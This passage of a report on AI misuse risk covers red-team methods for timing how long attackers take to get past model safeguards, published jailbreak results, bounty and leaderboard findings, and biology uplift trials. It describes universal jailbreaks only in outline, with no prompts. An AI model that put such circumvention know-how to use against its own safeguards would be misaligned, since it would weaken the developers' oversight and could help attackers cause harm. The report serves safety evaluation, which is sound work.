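The number of attempts may also depend on the chance of success. Righetti points out that a person who expects a year of work and a 1 per cent chance of success is less likely to begin than one who expects three months and 20 per cent. The AI scenario therefore doubles the attempt rates of graduates and others. This increase is modest compared with the elevenfold rise in the graduates' laboratory success, but it accounts for nearly half of the added risk. With attempt rates held at today's level, the rounded inputs give a yearly risk of about 0.7 per cent instead of 1.1.

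A reviewer who asks one panel about attempts and another about success will miss how expected success affects the number of attempts. It is better to give the first panel two or three success rates and ask how many attempts it expects at each. The question should also state what attackers believe about their chances, because people decide whether to try based on the success they expect. News of a jailbreak could increase attempts even if the jailbreak no longer works, and a reputation for strong safeguards could reduce them.

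Cybercrime now provides some evidence of how quickly the number of attempts can change. Martin (2026) reported on 22 September 2026, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates for months without a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were using automated hacking tools with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models.

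The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC found no new kinds of weakness behind these attacks and said the tools gave typical attackers no new capability. This is evidence that the number of attempts can rise within weeks even when the most skilled attackers gain no new capability. A reviewer should therefore not assume that attempts will stay constant merely because a model showed no new capability in tests.

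Martin's article gives no counts, so it cannot supply a multiplier for the four-factor equation. The rise may also look larger than it is, because the automated tools are easy to detect. The evidence also concerns people who already had a motive. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change the goals of hostile actors but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency, which in the equation mainly means more attempts per attacker. This is weak evidence about whether AI would lead more people to attempt an epidemic, where the main unknown is how many people have any intent at all.

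A company also has to decide which attacks belong in the baseline and which count towards its model's uplift. Attacks with existing open models would happen whether or not the company releases its next model, so they raise the baseline. Attacks through illegally resold access to the company's own model count towards its uplift, to the extent that the attackers could not have done as well with another tool.

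## Estimating how long it takes to get past safeguards

Every attempt takes time, and most attackers have a limited amount of it. Circumvention time is the working time an attacker spends getting past safeguards to obtain a given amount of help. A company can measure this time before release.

### One request, a set of requests or a universal jailbreak

A reported time means little unless the company says how much help it bought:

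- For one request, the clock stops when the guarded model answers about as well as the unguarded model would.
- For a set of requests, it stops when the attacker has useful answers to all of them, or to a stated share.
- For a universal jailbreak, it stops when the attacker has a reusable method that works on nearly any request.

If each request needs its own jailbreak, and each jailbreak takes two hours to find, 20 requests take 40 hours and 200 take 400. If a universal jailbreak takes 30 hours to find and five minutes to apply, 20 requests take about 32 hours and 200 take about 47. A company could truthfully say that the same safeguards take two hours to get past or 30, depending on which kind of jailbreak it measures. Clymer and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal only if software can apply it automatically or a person can apply it with trivial effort, so a method that an expert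 has to rework for each request does not qualify.

The difference matters most for long tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models released in July, explains that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. OpenAI therefore worries more about universal jailbreaks than about ones that work on a single task. It argues that if every exchange needed its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort would grow exponentially with the number of exchanges. That is true if each failure sends the attacker back to the start, but if the attacker can keep earlier progress, the effort grows only in proportion to the number of exchanges, which may still be enough to deter most people.

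Working time also differs from calendar time. An attacker who can spare eight hours a week needs five weeks to put in 40 hours, and a company that updates its classifiers daily will have changed them 35 times by then.

### How to run the measurement

Clymer and colleagues propose a test that starts with a set of harmful requests. Specialists in the threat write them to cover each stage of the route to harm, in the proportions a real attacker would need. If the real requests would teach the red team something dangerous, the developer can substitute safer ones, but it has to show that the safeguards are equally strict with both. The people who build the safeguards should not see the requests, or they may tune the safeguards to the test.

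Each red teamer then tries to get the requests answered. They can reword a request, break it into parts and combine passages from several conversations. A grader scores what they submit from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model), and the red teamer moves on once the score is high enough. Each person's results form a curve that shows how many requests they have fulfilled after each hour of work. A steady climb suggests that they are getting past the safeguards one request at a time, while a long flat stretch followed by a sudden jump suggests that they have found a universal jailbreak.

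Grading rules affect how long red teamers take to get past safeguards. In one Anthropic bounty that Clymer and colleagues describe, participants could submit an answer every five minutes with no penalty for wrong ones. A real attacker has no grader and may lose weeks to a wrong answer, so this rule makes the measured time shorter than the time a real attacker would need. Penalising wrong submissions would make the test more realistic, but this works only if the red teamers don't already know the answers.

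The developer tests account bans and identity checks separately, because red teamers who kept getting banned would spend their time opening accounts instead of looking for vulnerabilities. In the main test, the developer only tells red teamers when it would have banned them, and adds to their total the time needed to replace each account. To estimate that time, a second team tries to get new accounts past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods the team cannot use. If a red teamer finishes in 25 hours but would have lost four accounts, and replacing each one takes five hours, the adjusted time is 45 hours.

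Red teaming can underestimate how long an attacker would need if it doesn't account for patching, the repair of known holes. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak may be able to use only a few answers a day before going back to the laboratory, and the next update may close the hole. A red teamer with the same jailbreak could finish the whole set of test requests in an afternoon. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer update the safeguards during the test, either every 24 hours or after as many answers as an attacker could use in a day (three in their example), whichever comes first. If red teamers rarely find a jailbreak, the developer can create variations of one they did find, give each variation to a different person, and measure how well patching works.

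### Who should be on the red team

The measured time should be shorter than a real attacker would need, so that any error makes the safeguards look weaker than they are. Clymer and colleagues set conditions on skill, pay and access to achieve this:

- The developer hires contractors with a record of getting past safeguards, and adds bounty participants so that the team tries a wider range of approaches.
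- Contractors earn a wage plus a bonus for raising the measured risk, while bounty participants earn money only for requests they fulfil. Nobody on the team owns shares in the company, since shareholders gain from a release.
- The team has at least the resources and information that attackers would have, including the internet, other AI models, a cash budget and any description of the safeguards that the company plans to publish. Its members can also start with the easiest requests, which a real attacker usually cannot.

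They also recommend dropping contractors who do much worse than the others, to keep the rest motivated. The developer should still publish the hours that the dropped contractors worked, because otherwise an auditor cannot tell how many people failed.

These conditions compare the average red teamer with the average novice, which is the right comparison if attackers work alone. But if attackers share what they find, everyone's circumvention time depends on the fastest attacker in the world, and a red team of 20 may not include anyone that fast.

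### Runs that end without a break

In an invented test, five red teamers have up to 40 hours each to find a universal jailbreak. Three succeed, after 6, 15 and 31 hours, and two run out of time. Statisticians call the two unfinished runs censored. The true times are longer than 40 hours, but nobody knows by how much. The estimated average depends on what the analyst does with them:

| Treatment of the unfinished runs | Calculation | Average time to a break |
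|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | (6 + 15 + 31) ÷ 3 | 17 hours |
| Pretend they succeeded at 40 hours | (6 + 15 + 31 + 40 + 40) ÷ 5 | 26 hours |
| Divide all hours worked by the number of breaks | (6 + 15 + 31 + 40 + 40) ÷ 3 | 44 hours |

The first two methods make the safeguards look weaker than they are. Treating the unfinished runs as infinite wouldn't help, because the average would then be infinite. The third method is correct if the chance of a break is the same in every hour. The analyst can also report the median, which doesn't require that assumption and is 31 hours here, because three of the five had succeeded by then. When runs stop at different times, the median can be estimated with the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a trial early.

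All these methods assume that the reason a run ended is unrelated to how close the tester was to a break. If testers give up because they are stuck, the true times are longer than estimated. If the company moves its best testers to another project just as they make progress, the true times are shorter. The test report should therefore record why each run ended.

When nobody gets past the safeguards, the data give only an upper bound on the rate of breaks. If breaks occur at a constant rate, the rule for failed attempts also applies to hours, so after *H* hours without a break, the rate is below about 3/*H* per hour with 95 per cent confidence. After 3,000 hours without a break, for example, the rate could still be as high as one per 1,000 hours.

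Anthropic's first large test of its classifiers produced almost exactly this result. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make a guarded model answer ten forbidden questions, and none found one jailbreak that worked on all ten. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a later version to the public for a week. About 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on eight questions, and four got through all eight, one of them with a clear universal jailbreak.

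The two test results are statistically close, although one sounds like a success and the other like a failure. With one break in *H* hours, the upper bound on the rate is about 4.7/*H*. For the public test, that bound is one break per 780 hours, compared with one per 1,000 for the first test. A reviewer who approved the safeguards after the first result should therefore not have been surprised by the second.

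The 3,000 hours also averaged only about 16 per person. If people need 100 hours of practice before they have any real chance, participants in a test like this would almost never find a break, however many took part. A company should therefore publish how the hours were distributed, and keep at least a few skilled people on the task for months.

### The first break among many searchers

An average of 1,000 hours sounds safe, since it is about six months of full-time work. But many people look for jailbreaks at once, some for money and some for fun. If *n* people search independently at the same constant rate, their rates add, and the expected time each of them has spent when the first one succeeds is

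average time for one person ÷ *n*.

If one searcher takes 1,000 hours on average to find a break, 50 searchers find the first one after an average of about 20 hours each. At 20 hours a week, that is one week. The chance of a break is 63 per cent within one week and 95 per cent within three.

Both figures are correct, and the reviewer has to decide which applies. An attacker who works alone and cannot buy a jailbreak needs the 1,000 hours. If the first person to succeed publishes or sells the method, everyone else needs only the time to find and copy it, plus any price charged. A 3,000-hour test that finds no jailbreak is possible in either situation, so it cannot show that one won't appear in the first week.

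This calculation relies on a constant rate and independent searchers. Neither assumption is realistic.

People learn as they search. OpenAI notes in its GPT-5.6 report that its outside red teamers build up knowledge and techniques over several launches. Suppose each person's chance of success per hour rises in proportion to the hours they have already spent, and the average time to success is still 1,000 hours. The first of the 50 then succeeds after about 141 hours, rather than the 20 hours given by a constant rate, because everyone's chance of success starts near zero. Assuming a constant rate would therefore overstate the risk in the first weeks after release and understate what a persistent person can do later.

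Differences in skill make the first break come sooner. If one of the 50 needs only 10 hours on average and the others need about 1,020, the overall average is still 1,000, but the first break comes after about seven hours.

Sharing can delay the first break or bring it forward. People who copy each other's failed ideas are no longer 50 separate searchers, but people who build on each other's partial successes may get there sooner. Tools also change the rate. In July 2026 OpenAI reported using more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip, in units equivalent to Nvidia's A100) on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported 200,000 for one part of the search on its next flagship model. A reviewer cannot tell from these totals which model received the harder test, because the second counts only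 the computing used by the model under attack, and OpenAI says its newer attack systems achieve more with the same amount of computing.

A measured time therefore goes out of date. Clymer and colleagues recommend that red teaming continue for as long as the model is available, and that the red team search the internet and black markets for new jailbreaks, as attackers would.

### Measured times

The longest public series of results comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models in partnership with the companies that make them. AISI reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The report compares two models released six months apart. Getting past the biological safeguards took an expert 10 minutes for the first model, using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven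 hours for the second, which required a new jailbreak.

AISI later tested the cyber safeguards of two OpenAI models. OpenAI reports that AISI took six hours to get past those of GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. The GPT-5.6 report says that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. The table lists these results with Anthropic's and those of the private firms that OpenAI hired.

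| Test | Testers | Effort | What counted as a break | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, earlier model, biology | Expert red teamer | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak with a high rate of compliance | Found |
| AISI, later model, biology | Expert red teamer | Over 7 hours | Same | Found |
| Anthropic, invited testers | 183 people | About 3,000 hours | One jailbreak that works on all ten questions | None |
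| Anthropic, public test | About 339 people | About 3,700 hours | Answers to all eight questions | Four people, one with a clear universal jailbreak |
| AISI, GPT-5.5, cyber | Experts | 6 hours | Prohibited content on every malicious request supplied | Found |
| AISI, GPT-5.6, cyber | Experts with extra access | Often within hours | Universal jailbreak, including for long tasks | Found in every round |
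| Private firms, GPT-5.6 | Four firms | Over a month | Prohibited content on several examples | Breaks found, then fixed |
| Private firms, GPT-6 Astra | Four firms | No hours given | Prohibited help with little loss of the model's ability | None |

The rows are hard to compare because they differ in almost every column. AISI's testers are specialists, and for GPT-5.6 they could see the monitoring system's reasoning, the exact wording of its policy and its verdict on each message, none of which attackers can see. Most of Anthropic's participants had only ordinary skill and access. These differences could explain why a few experts succeeded within hours, while hundreds of people had needed thousands of hours.

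A time from a single run is also less precise than it looks. If a search succeeds at a constant rate and one run ends after seven hours, the true average could be anywhere from about 2 to 136 hours, with 90 per cent confidence. AISI describes the difference in effort between its two biological tests as 40-fold. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in the same direction about once in 43 comparisons, so the second model was probably harder to break. On the same assumptions, though, the true ratio could be anything from about 2 to 800. Having several experts work separately on each model would narrow this range far more than having one expert work on more models.

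A reviewer also cannot assume that the time it takes to get past safeguards on one model or subject applies to another. AISI found that biological safeguards usually took much longer to get past than other safeguards on the same model, and that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. How hard a model was to break depended most on how much effort the company had put into its defences, and more capable models were not reliably harder to break.

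Fixing one jailbreak does not necessarily make the next one take longer to find. OpenAI tested its strongest automated jailbreak against GPT-5.6 on a set of hacking tasks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6 per cent without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10 per cent of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI improved the safeguards. OpenAI had also worked to fix jailbreaks that AISI found, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones. For GPT-5.5, a configuration error kept AISI from checking the final fix. The most useful figure after a fix is how long the same team needs to find another jailbreak, and companies should publish it.

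The result for GPT-6 Astra is the most encouraging in the table, but it is censored and no duration is given. The same result could come from 50 hours of work or 5,000, and the bound on the rate would differ by a factor of 100. OpenAI's own automated searches did find further jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks, which the company says it then addressed. OpenAI's testers could see the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, an advantage outside attackers lack.

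Bounties can supply the missing hours needed to estimate circumvention time, but only if the organiser records how long participants tried, including those who failed. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that made ChatGPT agent answer ten biological and chemical questions, and a smaller prize for getting all ten answered with several jailbreaks. The two prizes correspond to two of the definitions above.

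In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI instead measured how much money an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably. It tested four leading models under identical conditions, which makes the comparison fairer than the one in the table. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken reliably for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could not be within the testers' spending. The results for those last two are again censored, since they show only that a reliable jailbreak costs more than the testers spent. Prices are also easy to compare with an attacker's budget. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' example has up to $30,000, more than 100 times the cost of jailbreaking either of the weaker models.

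### Delay, detection and response

Engineers who protect nuclear sites have long treated delay as only one part of a defence. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, developed a method that rates a site's protection as

*chance of interruption × chance of neutralization*.

Interruption means guards arrive before the intruder finishes, and neutralization means they then stop the intruder. Suppose a thief needs two minutes to cross a fence, three to force a door and ten to open a vault, and the guards need eight minutes to arrive. An alarm at the fence or the door leaves them enough time. An alarm that sounds when the vault is half open leaves only five minutes, which is not enough. If the fence alarm detects half of all thieves and the door alarm detects 80 per cent of the rest, the chance of interruption is 90 per cent. If the guards then stop the thief 80 per cent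 of the time, the site's protection is 72 per cent effective. A second fence without an alarm would slow the thief but would not raise this figure, because delay helps only after detection.

In an invented case, an attacker needs 60 hours to find a universal jailbreak, and every ten hours of probing carries a 20 per cent chance that the company's monitors flag the account. The chance of a flag during the search is therefore 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74 per cent. The company acts on flags within two days, but half of the people it bans get back in, so it stops 37 per cent of attackers. Doubling the search time to 120 hours raises that to 47 per cent, while keeping it at 60 hours and making bans work 90 per cent of the time raises it to 66 per cent. In this case, the company would gain more from better identity checks to keep banned users out than from doubling the search time. The calculation assumes that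 detection and blocking fail independently, but a jailbreak that gets past a classifier may also keep it from raising an alarm.

A developer has to correct a dangerous deployment before attackers can use it to cause large-scale harm. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer does this within a month. They consider this fast enough if an attack takes months of work, but too slow if a universal jailbreak would let someone cause large-scale harm within days. They leave such fast attacks as an open problem. They also suggest that companies rehearse their response before release, as guards at a nuclear site do. A rehearsal would give the reviewer a measured response time to compare with the circumvention time.

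The analogy has limits. Unlike stolen material, an answer that an attacker has copied cannot be recovered. A published jailbreak can also remove the delay for everyone, whereas breaking into one vault does not open others of the same design. And if a company releases a model's weights, the files that anyone needs to run it, users can switch off its monitors and the company can no longer patch it. The company then cannot detect attacks or respond to them, so any remaining circumvention time only delays the attacker's success. AISI found that the safeguards on such models can be bypassed quickly.

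## Estimating how much help the model gives with safeguards in place

If an attacker spends 40 hours on a jailbreak and gets answers that a free model would have given, the release has added nothing to the risk. A reviewer therefore needs to estimate the remaining uplift, which is how much the guarded model still raises an attacker's chance of success over the baseline.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary term because the term doesn't specify how a study works, what quantity it estimates or the direction of the effect. To make an uplift figure precise, a reviewer has to name the two scenarios it compares.

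### Three worlds

A company can keep a model back, release it without safeguards or release it with them. Let *B*, *U* and *G* be the chance that an attempt succeeds in each of these worlds (baseline, unguarded and guarded):

- *U* − *B* is the uplift of the unguarded model.
- *U* − *G* is the part of that uplift that the safeguards prevent.
- *G* − *B* is the remaining uplift.

In the data-theft example, the three chances were 6 per cent without the model, 12 per cent with the unguarded model and 8 per cent with the safeguarded model. The unguarded model adds 6 percentage points, and the safeguards prevent 4 of them, leaving 2.

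The release decision depends on the remaining uplift, but few studies measure it. Most trials compare an unguarded model with the internet, which gives *U* − *B*. Testing the same model with its safeguards on and off gives *U* − *G*. Subtracting the second result from the first gives the remaining uplift only if both studies used similar people, the same tasks and the same measure of success.

### Ratios and differences

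Researchers report uplift as either a ratio or a difference, and the two measures can rank models in opposite order. Suppose one company's model raises novices' chance of success from 1 to 5 per cent, and another's raises trained biologists' chance from 20 to 40 per cent. The first model looks worse by ratio, because it multiplies the chance of success by five and the second only doubles it. The second looks worse by difference, because it adds 20 successes per 100 attempts and the first adds four.

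The rankings can conflict only because the baselines differ. If both companies had tested the same people on the same task, the model with the larger ratio would also have had the larger difference.

The harm a model adds depends on the difference between attackers' success rates with and without it. But a difference measured in a trial may not apply to real attackers, who start from a different baseline success rate. The ratio of the two rates sometimes carries over better, provided the real attackers' baseline is low enough that multiplying it by the ratio gives no more than 100%. Trial reports should therefore include each group's success rate, so that reviewers can calculate both the difference and the ratio.

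Some trials report a third measure, the odds ratio, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary ratio. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with language models were "4.16 times more accurate" than novices with only the internet. That figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, or roughly 3.5 times. The gap between the two measures grows with the baseline. From a baseline of 20 per cent, an odds ratio of 4.16 gives an accuracy of 51 per cent, but a reviewer who multiplied the baseline by 4.16 would get 83 per cent.

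### The moving baseline

The baseline depends on the best alternative attackers would still have, which may be the internet, a rival company's model or an open-weight model that anyone can download and run.

Suppose an attacker has a 2 per cent chance of success with the internet alone, 5 per cent with the best open-weight model and 6 per cent with a company's guarded model. The guarded model adds 4 percentage points over the internet but only 1 over the best alternative. Six months later, someone publishes an open-weight model that gives attackers an 8 per cent chance. The guarded model now adds nothing, although nobody has changed its safeguards. The best alternative can also get worse, for example if a rival fixes a badly guarded model that attackers relied on, and then the company's model adds more. This is less likely than the alternative improving, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight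 model that people have already copied.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small pre-launch trial in which Reflection, Beam's developer, used this kind of baseline. Novices planned the reconstruction of a virus that could serve as a weapon, some using Beam and others using Kimi K3, an open-weight model. The Beam group's plans scored lower, and fewer of them scored above zero. The result is not statistically significant and covers one virus, so it is only weak evidence that Beam adds nothing to what Kimi K3 already offers. The comparison also doesn't show how much either model helps beyond what is available on the internet.

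A moving baseline can hide a large cumulative uplift when many companies use it. If ten companies release models in turn, and each model raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point over the best alternative, that chance climbs from 2 to 12 per cent, but no reviewer sees an uplift above one point. Reviewers should therefore report *B* and *G* as well as the difference, and keep one comparison against a fixed-date baseline, as the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic do.

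Attackers also don't always use the best alternative. Running a large open-weight model takes money and some skill, so someone who lacks either may get real help from a guarded chatbot. The baseline should be the average success of the attackers in the scenario, given the tools they would actually use.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far, from Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one group, of 77 people, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resemble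 making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions.

The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial estimates something close to the uplift of unguarded models. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
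|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (not significant) |
| All three core tasks, pooled estimate | | | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| A typical task, pooled estimate | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The first row depends on the nine people who succeeded, four with models and five without. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 40.4 per cent of people with models and 18.8 per cent of the others would succeed. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The pooled estimates use more of the data by combining results from all five tasks, but the researchers chose that analysis after the trial.

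"No significant uplift" is therefore a poor summary for a safeguard review. If 6.6 per cent of people succeed without models, the interval in the first row is consistent with success rates from 1.6 to 17 per cent with them. The upper end is a gain of about 11 percentage points, slightly more than Righetti assumed in the AI scenario for science graduates. A reviewer should use the whole interval in the risk estimate, because assuming a ratio of 1 would leave out that possible gain.

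Participants with models also got further. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. That group also successfully grew cells about six days sooner. These differences matter because an attacker can keep going after eight weeks, though partial progress does not guarantee success.

One explanation for the small effect is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation. But more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory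 skills, so inexperience is a weak protection.

Bad advice is another explanation. Hong and colleagues noticed that the models often recommended the wrong DNA fragments and reagents. RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio later analyzed the participants' conversations, confirming that incorrect advice was frequent and finding that models from 2026 advise more accurately (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). If bad advice held participants back, the trial's estimate is already too low for current models, but if the main obstacle was hands-on skill, the estimate will stay accurate for longer. Only repeating the trial with newer models could settle how much each mattered.

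### Trials on paper and on screen

Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, so most uplift trials ask people to answer questions or write plans. Zhang and colleagues ran one of the few in which participants used models with safeguards in place. Their 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology tasks, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. The odds ratio was 4.16 (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). On a test of practical virology problems, novices with models scored 27.7 per cent, novices without them scored 5.1 per cent, and experts with only the internet scored 22.2 per cent.

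Of these trials, this one comes closest to measuring remaining uplift, but it has three gaps. The tasks included general science questions that safeguards don't need to block. Participants could consult several models, so the result reflects the models' combined effect, while a release decision concerns only one model. No group used models without safeguards, so the trial can't show how much help the safeguards prevented.

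Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 per cent of participants with models had little difficulty getting information despite the safeguards. This measure is weaker than it sounds because it counts everyone whose responses gave no indication of difficulty, including people who never met a refusal or who met one and didn't mention it.

Company trials, by contrast, usually remove the safeguards. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who could use an unguarded Claude 4 model wrote better plans, with fewer critical mistakes, than those who had only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the uplift as 2.53-fold for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for the smaller Sonnet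 4, without uncertainty intervals. It also lists two trials from 2024 that found no significant uplift, one with 15 teams and one with 30 experts. In Anthropic's laboratory pilot that year, with eight people and basic tasks, both groups did well and the model made no visible difference.

Anthropic's more recent system cards describe trials with experts. All the results below come from "helpful-only" versions of the newest model, which Anthropic prepared without the usual refusals.

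| Model | Participants and task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 28 biologists in three groups wrote a protocol for recovering a virus | Internet only, or the older Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 critical failures on average, against 6.6 with Opus 4.6; significantly better protocols than with the internet only |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Six biologists, each paired with an AI expert, planned a defence against a crop disease | Specialists and generalists, all with the model | Two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |
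| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Five biologists, same task | Same | Specialists slightly ahead, but graders couldn't reliably tell the teams apart |

None of these results measures a change in the chance of success. Anthropic explains that in the Mythos Preview trial, any one of 18 possible critical failures would ruin the procedure. The best protocol still had two, so every protocol would have failed with or without the model. The drop in average failures from 6.6 to 4.3 suggests progress toward success, but a reviewer can't enter the ratio of those averages in the four-factor equation. Anthropic adds that there is a significant gap between writing even a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

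The crop-disease exercises tested whether the model can replace specialist knowledge, and every group had access to the model. For Mythos 5, Anthropic concludes that this access appeared to cancel out the specialists' advantage. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. This is useful evidence that more people could attempt expert work, but it relies on graders' guesses about how long the work would have taken without the model.

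Experts who rate a model's help directly don't always agree either. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists to score uplift from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). Biologists gave a median score of 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

Companies have good reason to test models without safeguards, since refusals would hide what a model can do. The results show whether the model needs strong safeguards, but they give only a rough upper bound on the uplift that remains with safeguards in place, for the people and tasks in the trial. That bound may be slightly too low, because Anthropic found that its helpful-only versions still occasionally refused or underperformed. A trial in which ordinary participants use the model with safeguards gives a lower bound, because a skilled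 attacker would try harder to get past the safeguards.

### What experts expect safeguards to achieve

When trials leave a gap this wide, a reviewer can ask experts to estimate the risk in each world. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises such a survey, published in July 2025. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median answers of the experts were:

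| Condition | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None stated | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both mitigations | 0.4% |

The first mitigation was to require that the most advanced models be proprietary, with closed weights, and to safeguard them against jailbreaking. The second was for major economies to legally require sellers of synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders.

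The mitigated figure applies to the 1.25 per cent scenario, so the two measures together remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds. A single company's safeguards do not account for all of that reduction. The experts assumed that every developer of the most advanced models would keep them closed, but one company can protect only its own model. An unknown share of the reduction also comes from DNA screening, which no AI company controls.

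The remaining uplift could also differ from 0.1 points, because screening would stop some attackers who don't use AI and so lower the baseline too. If the risk with screening but without the new AI capability were 0.2 per cent, the remaining uplift would be 0.2 points. To isolate the effect of safeguards, a survey would have to keep screening the same in all three worlds.

The first condition was also already true. Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Experts who accepted both that finding and their own answers should have raised their estimate from 0.3 per cent towards 1.5 per cent. When the institute later surveyed another panel, the median was still 0.3 per cent, even though the question also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The panels had different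 members, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, but it is a reason to doubt that people will revise their estimates as much as they predict.

### Predicting the trial

The later panel had a harder test because it predicted the Active Site results before anyone knew them. It consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares their median predictions for the three core tasks with the outcome.

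| | Internet only | With models | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Whole panel | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest to both success rates, and the virologists did worst, greatly overestimating how often novices would succeed. But the virologists' medians imply the smallest ratio between the two rates, almost equal to the pooled estimate of 1.32, so they were more realistic about how much a model would multiply novices' success. With only 17 virologists, this could be chance, but a reviewer might reasonably ask forecasters for the baseline and specialists for the ratio, then compare the result with each group's own estimate.

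When 65 of the panel's members learned the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The institute also asked what they would believe if a repeat of the trial with newer models found a fivefold uplift, with 25 per cent of people succeeding with models and 5 per cent without. Their median estimate then rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, or to 1.3 per cent if half of the participants succeeded.

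These answers fit a simple model in which about a third of the existing risk grows in proportion to novices' laboratory success and the rest stays the same. A fivefold uplift then multiplies the total risk by ⅔ + 5 × ⅓, or about 2.3. The unchanged part would include the risk from skilled attackers, who need less help, and from accidents, since the question covered laboratory leaks as well as deliberate releases. Applying a fivefold laboratory uplift to the whole risk would therefore overstate the increase.

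The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. They predicted that 7 per cent of people with models would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. They had overestimated the results of the first trial, but forecasters had also expected AI to take longer to match virologists on the troubleshooting test, so an error in either direction is plausible.

### From a trial to a real attacker

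A trial like Active Site's gives good evidence about one part of the estimate, which is whether the models tested helped the participants with the laboratory tasks they were given. Because participants were assigned to groups at random, any difference between the groups was caused by the models or by chance. Applying the result to an attacker requires further judgments, some of which raise the estimate while others lower it.

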